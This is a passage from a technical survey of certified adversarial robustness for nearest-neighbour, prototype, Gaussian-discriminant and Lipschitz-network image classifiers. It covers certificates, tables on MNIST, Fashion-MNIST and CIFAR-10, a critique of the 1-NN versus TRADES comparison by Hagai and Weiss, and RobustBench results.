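A distance learned for accuracy alone can be easy to attack. Suppose one pixel always differs by 0.02 between two classes and hardly varies within either. If G multiplies that pixel by 1,000, the classes are 20 apart in the learned distance and 1-NN makes almost no errors. But an adversary still needs to change the pixel by only 0.01. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) makes the general point that a classifier can be sensitive to small changes in the input even when the gap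 in the learned distance is wide.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, therefore measure the radius in the original input space. Let a be an example of the same class as x, and b an example of another class. The smallest L2 change to x that makes b at least as close as a is

(|G(x − b)|² − |G(x − a)|²) / (2|GᵀG(a − b)|),

or zero if this is negative. If G leaves inputs unchanged, this is the pairwise bound of 2019. Doubling G multiplies the top and the bottom by four, so stretching everything gains nothing. In the one-pixel example the formula gives 0.01 however much G stretches the pixel.

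The radius grows when G suppresses differences within a class. If x is at (0, 0), a at (0, 1) and b at (2, 0), the bound with ordinary Euclidean distance is 3/(2√5), or about 0.67. The bound rises to about 0.93 if G halves the second coordinate, and to 1 if G ignores that coordinate.

Training starts from Euclidean distance. For each training example, the algorithm samples one nearby example of the same class and one of another class, computes the bound, and adjusts G to increase it. It does not compare the example with itself, because that distance is zero under every G. The boundaries between cells are still flat after a linear map, so quadratic programs again give the exact radius for 1-NN.

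The table gives the exact percentage of test inputs on which 1-NN was wrong or could be made wrong by a perturbation within a given L2 radius. Neighbourhood components analysis and large-margin nearest neighbour are standard methods that learn a distance for accuracy.

| Distance | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, 1.0 | MNIST, 2.0 | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, 0.5 | Fashion-MNIST, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
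| Euclidean | 3.3 | 27.4 | 78.8 | 14.5 | 38.1 | 60.6 |
| Neighbourhood components | 2.5 | 45.2 | 97.7 | 11.6 | 53.8 | 83.4 |
| Large-margin | 3.2 | 99.9 | 100 | 14.2 | 75.6 | 99.1 |
| Robust metric learning | 2.4 | 22.2 | 75.7 | 12.7 | 34.8 | 56.8 |

Large-margin learning left accuracy on MNIST almost unchanged and reduced robust accuracy at a radius of 1 from 72.6% to 0.1%. The robust method had the lowest error, or tied for it, at every nonzero radius on all six datasets. (The same group's 2019 paper gave plain 1-NN an error of 23.5% on Fashion-MNIST instead of 14.5%, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.)

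A linear map helps most when some directions are mostly noise. The improvement over Euclidean distance was modest on images but much larger on Splice, a dataset on which plain 1-NN does badly. On Splice, the error without an attack fell from 32.0% to 13.0%, and the error at a radius of 0.2 fell from 67.7% to 37.0%. On Pendigits, a set of handwritten digits, the error at the same radius fell only from 34.7% to 34.4%.

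For a vote among 11 neighbours, Wang, Liu and colleagues could compute only upper and lower bounds on the robust error. On MNIST at a radius of 2, the learned distance had a certified error of 76.0%, the upper bound, and an attack succeeded on 16.0% of inputs, the lower bound. Euclidean distance gave 81.4% and 20.4%. Learning the distance lowered both bounds but left them 60 percentage points apart.

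The approach in *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* enlarges the largest ball around each training example in which the nearest neighbour's label stays the same. Its experiments tested accuracy and resistance to noise. Random noise is a weaker test than an attack because it rarely points in the worst direction.

### Prototypes and their certificates

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a small set of labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. The older name for this approach is learning vector quantization. Training can move the prototypes, so they need not coincide with any training example. Prediction is faster than searching the whole training set because there are far fewer points to compare.

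The half-margin certificate applies to prototypes just as it does to training examples. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann pointed this out in 2020 and took the certificate into account when training prototypes. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, report that certifying a whole test set this way takes about as long as certifying one CIFAR-10 image with randomized smoothing.

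Their training objective divided the margin by the sum of the two distances, so it did not exactly match the certificate. Distances of 1 and 3 score 2/4 = 0.5, while distances of 10 and 12 score 2/22, or about 0.09, although the certified radius is 1 in both cases.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, instead train on the pairwise bound itself. They maximise the average over the training set of

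min(pairwise bound, R),

where R is a cap. Without a cap, training could buy a very large radius at one example by giving up a small one at another. Take two examples with radii of 0.5 and 5 and a cap of 2. Changing the radii to 0 and 6 raises the plain average from 2.75 to 3, but lowers the capped average from 1.25 to 1. A misclassified example counts with a negative radius, so training still learns which way to move the prototypes.

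They also require the attacked input to be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For their classifier with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST, the average L2 radii were as follows.

| Method | Average radius |
|---|---|
| Half the margin | 0.39 |
| Pairwise bound | 1.86 |
| Pairwise bound with valid pixels | 1.96 |
| Exact | 1.99 |

Half the margin is only a fifth of the true radius here. As with training examples, this bound is loosest when two stored points are close together and far from the input, and nothing in the training discourages that arrangement. The bound had also substantially understated the robustness of the earlier prototypes. Saralajew and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 34.4% on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.58, but Voráček and Hein computed the exact robust accuracy of the same model as 67.1%.

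Computing the bounds for the entire MNIST test set took 33 seconds. An exact L2 calculation took about half a second per image and required solving, on average, fewer than two of a possible 3,600 quadratic programs.

### Which distances allow an exact answer

The classifier's distance can differ from the norm that limits the adversary. Voráček and Hein worked out when one can find the exact radius efficiently, including for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels.

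| Distance used by the classifier | L1 budget | L2 budget | L-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Efficient |
| L2 | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| L-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Euclidean distance is the easy case because the boundaries between its cells are flat. Only the denominator of the pairwise bound changes with the norm used to measure the perturbation. For L-infinity, |a − b| becomes the sum of the absolute coordinate differences between the two prototypes, and for L1 it becomes the largest of those differences. With x at (0, 0), a at (−1, 1) and b at (0, 3), the bound is 7/(2√5) ≈ 1.57 in L2, 7/6 ≈ 1.17 in L-infinity and 7/4 = 1.75 in L1.

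L-infinity distance is hard for a different reason. An attacked input is far from a prototype if it differs greatly from it in any one pixel. To be far from several prototypes of its own class, the input must therefore satisfy several conditions of the form "this pixel or that pixel is extreme". Voráček and Hein show that such conditions can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem in logic.

This complicates the advice to use the same distance for the classifier and the budget. With L-infinity for both, half the margin is a valid certificate, but no efficient method can find the exact radius in every case unless P equals NP. Fast lower bounds still exist for L-infinity classifiers. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, they gave a certified accuracy of 78.68%, close to the 78.86% accuracy under attack.

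### Prototypes against neural networks on MNIST

The next table compares accuracies on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.58. The networks are from 2021 and 2022 and also have deterministic certificates.

| Classifier | No attack | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained on the pairwise bound | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Earlier prototypes (Saralajew and colleagues) | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
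| Plain 1-NN | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| GloRob network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| Orthogonal-convolution network | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| LocLip network | 96.3% | 55.8% | 78.2% |

With 4,000 learned prototypes, the classifier stored one-fifteenth as many points as 1-NN and was robust on 73.0% of test images, compared with 47.3% for 1-NN. Both figures are exact, so this is strong evidence that learning the points helps.

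The comparison with networks is less clear. The prototypes had the highest certified accuracy of any deterministic method, about ten points above the best network. But attacks failed on 81.9% of images for the GloRob network, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 62.8% to 81.9%. The prototypes may lead mainly because their certificate is exact, though someone who needs proof of robustness would still choose them from this table.

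Randomized smoothing gives certificates that hold with high probability rather than certainty. One smoothed network had a certified accuracy of 81.8% at a budget of 1.5, compared with 75.5% for the prototypes. At a budget of 2, the smoothed network certified no images, while the prototypes were robust on 56.1% of them.

Because the robustness of an L2 classifier can be computed exactly for all three norms, Voráček and Hein also tested robustness to several budgets at once. Their prototype classifier was correct on 85.8% of test images and remained correct under any change within an L1 budget of 1, an L2 budget of 0.3 or an L-infinity budget of 0.1. A network trained for this purpose had a certified robust accuracy of 79.2%, and its true robust accuracy was at most 87.6%.

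Prototypes did worse against larger L-infinity changes. At a budget of 0.3, prototypes using L-infinity distance reached about 79% certified accuracy with the new training and 81% with the old, while the best certified network reached 93.1%.

### CIFAR-10 and a perceptual distance

Pixel distance worked poorly on photographs even with learned prototypes. On CIFAR-10, the prototypes raised accuracy from 35.7% for plain 1-NN to 49.2%, and exact robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 from 25.7% to 36.4%. The GloRob network did much better, with 77.0% accuracy without an attack and 58.4% certified accuracy at a budget of about 0.14. The prototypes were robust on 41.9% of images at that budget.

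Voráček and Hein therefore changed the distance to LPIPS, a measure meant to agree with human judgements of similarity. It passes both images through a fixed neural network, here AlexNet, normalises the activations at several layers, and takes the Euclidean distance between them. For a nearest-prototype classifier in this feature space, every image within the certified LPIPS distance of an input gets the same label as that input.

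The activations are never negative and have a fixed length at each position in a layer, so they occupy only part of a product of spheres. Much of a ball around an input in feature space corresponds to no image. Voráček and Hein used these facts to rule out impossible attacks, which raised certified accuracy considerably.

Their prototype classifier was 80.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, with a certified accuracy of 40.5% at the LPIPS budget used in earlier work. An adversarially trained network from that work was 71.6% accurate and resisted attacks on 9.8% of images. The prototype classifier resisted the same kind of attack on 70.3% of images, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%.

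The certificate gives no useful guarantee against small pixel changes. Under L-infinity attacks, accuracy fell to 23% at a budget of 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, it was 5%. Tiny pixel changes can evidently cause large changes in AlexNet's activations, which an LPIPS budget does not cover.

### When the adversary may change only a few pixels

Some attacks change a few pixels by any amount, for example by placing bright dots on an image. The natural distance for these attacks is the number of pixels that differ. It obeys the triangle inequality, but it is a poor way to compare photographs or scans, because slight noise makes nearly every pixel differ between two similar images.

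Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) address this in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* by storing boxes instead of points. Each box specifies a range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, so variation within the ranges does not increase the distance. The classifier, Box-NN, chooses the label of the nearest box.

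Changing q pixels alters the distance to any box by at most q, so the label cannot change while 2q is less than the margin. If an image has 3 pixels outside the nearest box and 12 outside the nearest box with another label, the margin is 9, and changing any 4 pixels cannot alter the prediction. The guarantee again covers changes smaller than half the margin, with distance counted in pixels to match the attack. Pal and colleagues reported better certified robustness to sparse attacks than earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

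### From a feature-space margin to an input radius

A network that maps images to features can put images of the same class close together even when their pixels differ. To turn a margin between features into a radius for pixels, one needs to know how much the network can magnify a change. Suppose its Lipschitz constant is L, so that moving the input by e moves the features by at most Le. Let m be the margin in feature space. By the usual argument, the label cannot change while

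Le < m/2, which is to say while e < m/(2L).

For example, if the nearest stored example of the predicted class is at distance 1 in feature space and the nearest of any other class is at distance 4, then the margin m is 3. With L = 10, the certified radius is 3/20 = 0.15. Certifying the L2 budget of 0.5 would require a margin above 10.

Multiplying all the features by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both m and L by ten. The encoder has to bring images of the same class together without also bringing the classes together. The certificate is at most D/2, where D is the input-space distance to the nearest stored image of another class, because that image's features are at most LD away and so m is at most LD. Plain 1-NN certifies (D − s)/2, where s is the input-space distance to the nearest same-class image, so an encoder can gain at most s/2.

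That is a lot on CIFAR-10, where s is nearly as large as D. The average L-infinity distance to the nearest training image of another class is 0.479, so the ceiling is about 0.24, far above the usual budget of 0.031. Learned features could in principle make up for the missing neighbours if they also work on images outside the training set.

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-NN (2018) finds the nearest training examples in the feature space of every layer of a network and checks whether their labels agree. If they disagree, the input may be unusual or adversarial. But no useful bound on L is known for the network, so a large margin in its features doesn't guarantee any particular radius at the input. Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient-based attack later found adversarial examples for Deep k-NN much more effectively than earlier attacks.

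### Encoders that cannot stretch distances

An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L is easy to compute for a simple network but usually too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues explain that a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If ten layers each have a constant of 2, the bound is 1,024, and a feature margin of 3 certifies a radius of only about 0.0015. The true constant may be much smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

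The more successful approach is to build every layer so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The encoder then has L ≤ 1, so half the feature margin is a certified radius for the image. Computing the certificate takes one pass through the network plus the neighbour search. Training must still produce large margins, because a constant function also has L ≤ 1 but cannot separate the classes.

Khan and colleagues use a method that needs less computation and encourages a small L without enforcing it. They add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if its features move by more than L times the length of the noise. They then freeze the network and learn one prototype per class. Each prototype is an image that a person can look at, and the frozen network converts it to features.

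On MNIST, with a target L of 0.032, the prototype model kept about 53% accuracy under a multi-step attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, while every model without the penalty fell to almost zero. Its accuracy was about 81% under a weaker one-step attack at the same budget, so these figures depend heavily on the attack. The average L2 change that a third attack needed rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, this average stayed at 0.194, while accuracy without an attack fell from 79.2% to 76.5%.

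Khan and colleagues state that their results are measured, not certified. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated the constraint. On average, the networks scaled the noise by a factor of 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10.

An average over random directions can be far below the true L. A function that copies one of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has an L of 1, because an adversary can put the entire change into that pixel. Random noise is spread over all the pixels, so it moves the output by only about 0.0285 times its length on average. The value measured for the MNIST network is almost exactly the same. The measurement is therefore compatible with an L of 1, about 30 times the target, which would make the true certificates about 30 times smaller than if L met the target.

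They also warn about a mistake from their preliminary experiments. Their attack maximised the training loss with the stretching penalty included, which pulled it away from changes that would alter the label, so the model looked much more robust than it was.

### Gaussian classes in pretrained features

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, replace the stored points with a description of each class. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and let π be the share of training examples in the class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score:

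−(z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) − log det Σ + 2 log π,

where z is the feature vector of the input. Statisticians know this rule as quadratic discriminant analysis.

If all classes are equally common and have the same spherical spread, the rule chooses the class with the nearest mean, which makes it a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class. In general it is not a nearest-neighbour rule, because each class has its own distance and the other two terms favour compact or common classes. Suppose one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on a line, and an equally common class has mean 10 and standard deviation 5. An input at 4 is closer to the first mean, but it is 4 standard deviations from that mean and only 1.2 from the second. The scores are −16 and about −4.7, so the classifier chooses the second class.

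The triangle inequality no longer gives a certificate when each class has its own distance. Emmanouilidis and colleagues instead bound how quickly the winning score can lose its lead. Let m now be the lead over the runner-up, let c be half the steepest slope of the lead over any other class at z, and let κ measure how strongly the lead can curve downwards (zero if it cannot). A move of length r leaves a lead of at least m − 2cr − κr², so the label is safe for any r below

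m / (c + √(c² + κm)).

In the example, m is about 11.3, c is 4.24 and κ is 0, so the certified radius is about 1.34, while the boundary is 1.64 away. For two equally common classes with the same spherical spread, the formula reduces to the pairwise bound between their means.

Dividing this radius by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L gives a radius at the input. The printed formula for this input radius multiplies only the square root by L, not the c beside it, which is probably a misprint. With L = 10 and κ = 0, an implementation that followed it would report a radius of m/(11c), almost twice the correct value of m/(20c).

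For their encoder, Emmanouilidis and colleagues started with FARE-4, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP made more resistant to attacks, and trained it further so that the features of each class would look more Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 they report 90.1% accuracy without an attack, and certified accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at L2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 60.2% at a budget of 0.5. On ImageNet they report 45.7% certified accuracy at a budget of 1. A method that first cleans the image with a diffusion model reached 67.0%, but it took about 36 minutes per image, while theirs took under three.

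The features need not be exactly Gaussian. If the true feature distribution differs from the fitted one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε, the certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than under the fitted distribution. For example, a divergence of 0.02 lowers it by at most ten percentage points. This result helps to predict accuracy, but the certificate at an individual input does not depend on it. The scores define a fixed classifier whatever the data distribution, so one can measure certified accuracy by counting the test inputs that it classifies correctly with a large enough radius.

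The certificate depends on L, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate near each image with CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around the image and extrapolates to the largest one. The extrapolation can miss a much steeper direction, which makes the estimate too low and the reported radius too large. The 78.2% is therefore an estimate of certified accuracy and is not directly comparable with the proven 73.0% for prototypes on MNIST or with the smoothing results in the same table. A proven L would be difficult to obtain for this encoder because CLIP models of this kind use attention layers, which Brau and colleagues exclude from their statement that networks built from standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant.

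## Plain 1-NN against adversarial training on image benchmarks (2024 to 2026)

Researchers working on learned distances and prototypes treated plain 1-NN as a baseline to improve on. In 2024, Hagai and Weiss argued that this baseline already beats adversarial training, the usual defence for neural networks, when the test includes attacks the networks were not trained on. They compared the two on 135 two-class image tasks, then compared 1-NN with 69 published networks. Their results show a weakness in adversarial training, but the evidence that 1-NN is the better classifier is much weaker, and some of the MNIST figures are almost certainly wrong.

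### The comparison

CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have ten classes each, which gives 45 pairs per dataset. Hagai and Weiss made each pair a separate task, such as telling dogs from frogs. They compared a 1-NN that used Euclidean distance between pixels with five versions of ResNet-18, a common network design of moderate size. Three of the five used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that had won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 entries.

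For a training image x with label y, TRADES searches within the perturbation budget for an image x′ that changes the network's output as much as possible. It then adjusts the network f to reduce

L(f(x), y) + L(f(x), f(x′))/λ,

where L measures disagreement. The term with y rewards correct answers and the term with x′ rewards stable ones, so a smaller λ puts more weight on stability.

Hagai and Weiss ran TRADES with its recommended settings and with the best settings for each task, chosen from 600 combinations on CIFAR-10 and fewer on the other datasets. They trained another version on L-infinity and L2 attacks together. The remaining two networks had no defence, and they stopped training one early. A single TRADES run took about two hours on one graphics card, while indexing the training images for 1-NN took a third of a second. At that rate, trying 600 settings takes about 52 days per task.

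The L-infinity budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each L2 budget was the L2 length of a change that alters every pixel value by the L-infinity maximum, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the other two datasets. The networks were attacked with APGD, a gradient-based attack, so their figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy. The evaluation used all the test images for CIFAR-10 but only 100 per task for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

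The table gives average accuracy on test images, in percent, over the 45 tasks from each dataset.

| Dataset and budget | 1-NN | Tuned TRADES | TRADES on both norms | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 75.1 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 58.8 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 1.74 | 53.0 | 27.9 | 28.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, no attack | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
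| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 79.4 | 97.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, L2 8.4 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, no attack | 97.4 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, L2 8.4 | 71.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

Tuned TRADES had higher robust accuracy than 1-NN on all three datasets under L-infinity attacks, the type it was trained against. Under L2 attacks, 1-NN was much more accurate. Without this tuning, TRADES with its recommended settings scored 58.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about the same as 1-NN.

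The undefended networks look undertrained. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images, but here TRADES with its recommended settings reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training on the same images. This doesn't affect the main comparison with TRADES, but it makes the "no defence" column a poor guide to what ordinary networks can do.

### What a constant answer would score

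CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so each two-class task is balanced. A classifier that assigns every image the same label is right on half of them, and no attack can change its output, so its robust accuracy is 50% at any perturbation budget.

At the L2 budget of 1.74, a classifier that always gives the same answer beats all five networks, the best of which scored 36.0%, and trails 1-NN by only three points. The 1-NN scores had a standard deviation of 9.3 points across tasks, so if they are roughly bell-shaped, the constant classifier beats 1-NN on more than a third of the tasks. At the L-infinity budget, the constant classifier trails 1-NN by about 9 points and tuned TRADES by about 23.

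1-NN is right on 75.1% of unattacked images, so it can distinguish between the classes. But its average robustness of 53.0% could include large differences between classes. If 1-NN were robust on 90% of dogs and 16% of frogs, the average would also be 53%, and under attack it would behave much like a classifier that always predicts "dog". Separate figures for each class would show whether this happens.

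Hagai and Weiss emphasize results on the training images, where 1-NN scored 100% on CIFAR-10 at both budgets. Tuned TRADES scored 74.6% in L-infinity and 29.3% in L2. However, 1-NN stores the training images, so its perfect score shows only that training images with different labels are far enough apart for these budgets.

The drop from training to test images is more informative. In L2, TRADES fell only from 29.3% to 27.9%, so it resisted these attacks poorly even on its training images. 1-NN fell from 100% to 53.0%, so its robustness around the stored images did not carry over to nearly half of the test images.

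### Two budgets but only one test

To summarise robustness to both norms, Hagai and Weiss averaged the L-infinity and L2 scores. On CIFAR-10, 1-NN averaged 55.8% and tuned TRADES averaged 50.6%, while always giving the same answer would average 50%. 1-NN was better than or comparable to tuned TRADES on 36 of the 45 tasks.

This average does not measure robustness to both kinds of attack. The L2 budget was set to 1.74, the L2 length of the largest change within the L-infinity budget, so the L2 adversary can make every change the L-infinity adversary can, and many others. An image safe from the L2 adversary is safe from both, so the accuracy against both is the L2 figure, 53.0% for 1-NN and 27.9% for tuned TRADES.

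This reading of the table increases 1-NN's lead from 5 points to 25. But the 25-point lead comes from a single test, with a perturbation budget about 3.5 times the standard 0.5. On that test, a classifier that always predicts the same class does almost as well as 1-NN.

The test is still reasonable for CIFAR-10. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, an L2 change of √3, or about 1.73. Changing every value in a ten-by-ten patch by a tenth of the full range gives the same L2 change. Neither changes the image's correct class. Hagai and Weiss checked by eye that the attacked images remain almost indistinguishable from the originals, so a network that classifies them differently has made a real mistake.

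### The MNIST budget is too large

On MNIST, the same calculation gives an L2 budget of 8.4, which is enough to flip about 70 pixels completely between black and white (8.4² ≈ 70.6). The pixels of MNIST have a mean of about 0.131 and a standard deviation of about 0.308, so a typical image has an L2 length of

√(784 × (0.131² + 0.308²)) ≈ 9.4.

The budget is therefore almost enough to erase a typical digit, and enough to erase a thin one entirely.

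Hagai and Weiss justify the L2 budget by assuming that the visibility of a change depends only on its length, not its direction. Under this assumption, people who cannot see a change of δ in every pixel also cannot see any other change of the same length. But a change of 0.3 in every pixel of a digit adds a grey haze, while flipping 70 pixels, a change of about the same length, can turn it into a different digit. The networks' near-zero L2 scores on MNIST are therefore weak evidence about their quality, because a good classifier should change its answer when the digit changes.

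This also makes the version of TRADES trained on both norms a poor test of that approach. On MNIST, its training included L2 attacks strong enough to replace one digit with another while keeping the old label. Its L-infinity accuracy was 5.8%, compared with 97.1% for the tuned version trained only on L-infinity attacks. Another network trained for several norms at once did much better in Voráček and Hein's MNIST comparison, with a certified robust accuracy of 79.2%, but the L2 budget there was 0.3, 28 times smaller.

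### The 1-NN figures on MNIST

The 1-NN figures for MNIST also conflict with each other. Accuracy is 85.4% in L2 and 79.4% in L-infinity, but every L-infinity attack also fits within the L2 budget, so exact L2 accuracy cannot be higher than exact L-infinity accuracy on the same test images. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap even if the figures came from different images. Each figure averages 4,500 test cases, and if those were independent, random variation would rarely produce a difference of more than about two points.

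Hagai and Weiss describe their 1-NN figures as exact, but their theorem is the half-margin certificate, which gives only a lower bound. (Their printed definition of a confidently classified example requires the margin to exceed −δ, but the proof correctly uses +δ.) If the L-infinity figure is a loose lower bound, that could explain the order of the two figures, but not why the L2 figure is so high.

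For a training image, the half-margin certificate at a budget of 8.4 requires every image of the other digit to be at least 16.8 away. Because pixel values are never negative, two images of typical L2 norm (9.4) are at most 9.4 × √2 ≈ 13.3 apart, reaching that distance only if no pixel is nonzero in both. Most pairs should therefore be much less than 16.8 apart, yet the reported L2 accuracy on MNIST training images is 99.4%.

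A test image might have a radius larger than half its margin, but Vos and Verwer's ceiling on robust accuracy applies to every classifier. If nearly all the test images in a balanced task can be paired with an image of the other digit less than 16.8 away, no classifier's robust accuracy can be much above 50%.

Earlier measurements support the same conclusion. For 1-NN on the digits 0 and 8, Wang, Liu and colleagues found successful L2 attacks with an average length of 2.494. The average exact radius cannot be larger than that, so at most 30% of the images they tested could have had a radius of 8.4 or more. This is only one of the 45 digit pairs, but an average of 85.4% over all pairs would require much higher percentages on most of the others.

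One possible cause is a missing square root. Hagai and Weiss searched for neighbours with FAISS, a software library that returns squared Euclidean distances by default. If the nearest example of the right class is 5 away and the nearest of the other class is 7 away, the margin is 2, which certifies a radius of only 1. But the squared distances are 25 and 49, and their difference of 24 would wrongly pass a test that requires a margin of 16.8. This is a guess, and there are other possible explanations, such as scaling the pixels differently for the two classifiers.

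The published code should show which explanation is right. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the repository as a set of notebooks and recorded no open issues, about this discrepancy or anything else. Until someone checks the code, the L2 figures for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also in doubt, since they probably came from it too. The exact programs from 2019 could also settle the question, and they are practical to run, since they took under two seconds per MNIST image even with all ten classes.

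### Ten classes and 69 published networks

In another experiment, Hagai and Weiss used all ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared 1-NN with 69 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against adversarial examples. All 69 were trained to resist L-infinity attacks, one of them on 50 million generated images as well as the original data. 1-NN did better than almost all of them against L2 attacks. It also had higher L-infinity accuracy on the training images.

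Voráček and Hein measured the accuracy of 1-NN on CIFAR-10 as 35.7% without an attack. They computed its exact robust accuracy as 25.7% at an L2 budget of 0.25, so it is at most 25.7% at the larger budget of 1.74. Always predicting the same class scores 10%, since CIFAR-10 has ten balanced classes.

The networks score very low on this test. A published TRADES network resisted L-infinity attacks on more than 54% of images, but L2 attacks of norm up to 1.74 succeeded on more than 95%, so 1-NN can score higher without being very robust. On unattacked images, most of the networks in the ranking are more than 80% accurate, which is more than twice the accuracy of 1-NN.

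### What the comparison does establish

The networks' failure under L2 attacks matters even if every 1-NN figure is wrong, and a better attack could only lower the networks' scores. On CIFAR-10, the L2 changes were nearly invisible, and most altered pixels in the examples changed by less than 8/255. A defender who measured only L-infinity accuracy would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness to small changes in general.

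Adding L2 attacks during training raised L2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 27.9% to 28.6%. This result covers one method at one large budget, so it does not show that adversarial training for several norms must fail.

The half-margin certificate for 1-NN covers every change to an image within its L2 radius, whichever attack produces it, including future ones. It also covers L1 changes of the same size, because the L2 length of a change is never greater than its L1 length. Covering an L-infinity budget requires a much larger L2 radius, so the guarantee still depends on the norm and the budget. It also applies only to images with a large enough margin.

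Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on raw pixels. They write that its performance with finite training data is "obviously" far from the state of the art, and suggest applying the idea in other feature spaces. As with the certified prototypes and encoders, doing so requires a bound on how much the feature map can magnify a change to the pixels.

### The best networks at standard budgets

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) ranks CIFAR-10 defences at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It tests each model with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some of which use the model's internals. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, because a defence can overfit to a standard test.

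In the April 2026 ranking, the best network correctly classifies 93.7% of unattacked images and has a robust accuracy of 73.7%, the share of images it classifies correctly under all known attacks. Robust accuracy is 53.1% for the original TRADES network and 44.0% for the best-known early form of adversarial training, from 2018. An ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy on unattacked images has a robust accuracy of zero.

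Stronger attacks have lowered several scores in the ranking. One network's score fell from 75.3% to 73.1%, which moved it out of first place, and another's fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. The score of a defence called k-winners-take-all fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The scores for adversarially trained networks are not guarantees, although the leading ones have held up under a good deal of testing.

Brau and colleagues report that training the top-scoring network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The researchers who trained it fitted a trend to their results, which predicts a plateau near 90% and suggests that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

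Provable accuracy at the same budget is much lower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses an adversarially trained teacher network to train a student network of the same design. The student learns to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, and its training also rewards answers that are easy to certify.

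The part of the training that makes certification easier uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. If u and v both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, 2u − v lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The label is safe if the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class. The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores links between units, as with the interval certificates for k-NN. After training, Melis and colleagues therefore use a slower, more precise verifier to count the certified images.

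The training objective is

(1 − α) × (disagreement with the teacher on attacked images) + α × (interval loss).

On TinyImageNet, lowering α increased accuracy both with and without attacks. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α became too small.

The table compares results on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, in percent. AD-CERT is the method of Melis and colleagues, and SortNet is an earlier network whose design limits its Lipschitz constant to 1. The 1-NN row uses the accuracy that Voráček and Hein report on unattacked images as an upper limit.

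| Classifier | L-infinity budget | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in RobustBench | 8/255 | 93.7 | 73.7 | None |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.8 | Not given | 40.4 |
| AD-CERT teacher | 8/255 | 73.6 | 42.0 | About 0 |
| AD-CERT student | 8/255 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| AD-CERT student | 2/255 | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| Plain 1-NN | 8/255 | 35.7 | At most 35.7 | At most 35.7 |

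At a budget of 8/255, SortNet is provably robust on more images than plain 1-NN classifies correctly without an attack. Networks also do better in L2. At the standard budget of 0.5, plain 1-NN is robust on at most 25.7% of images, while the best earlier method in Emmanouilidis and colleagues' comparison was certified robust on 60.2%.

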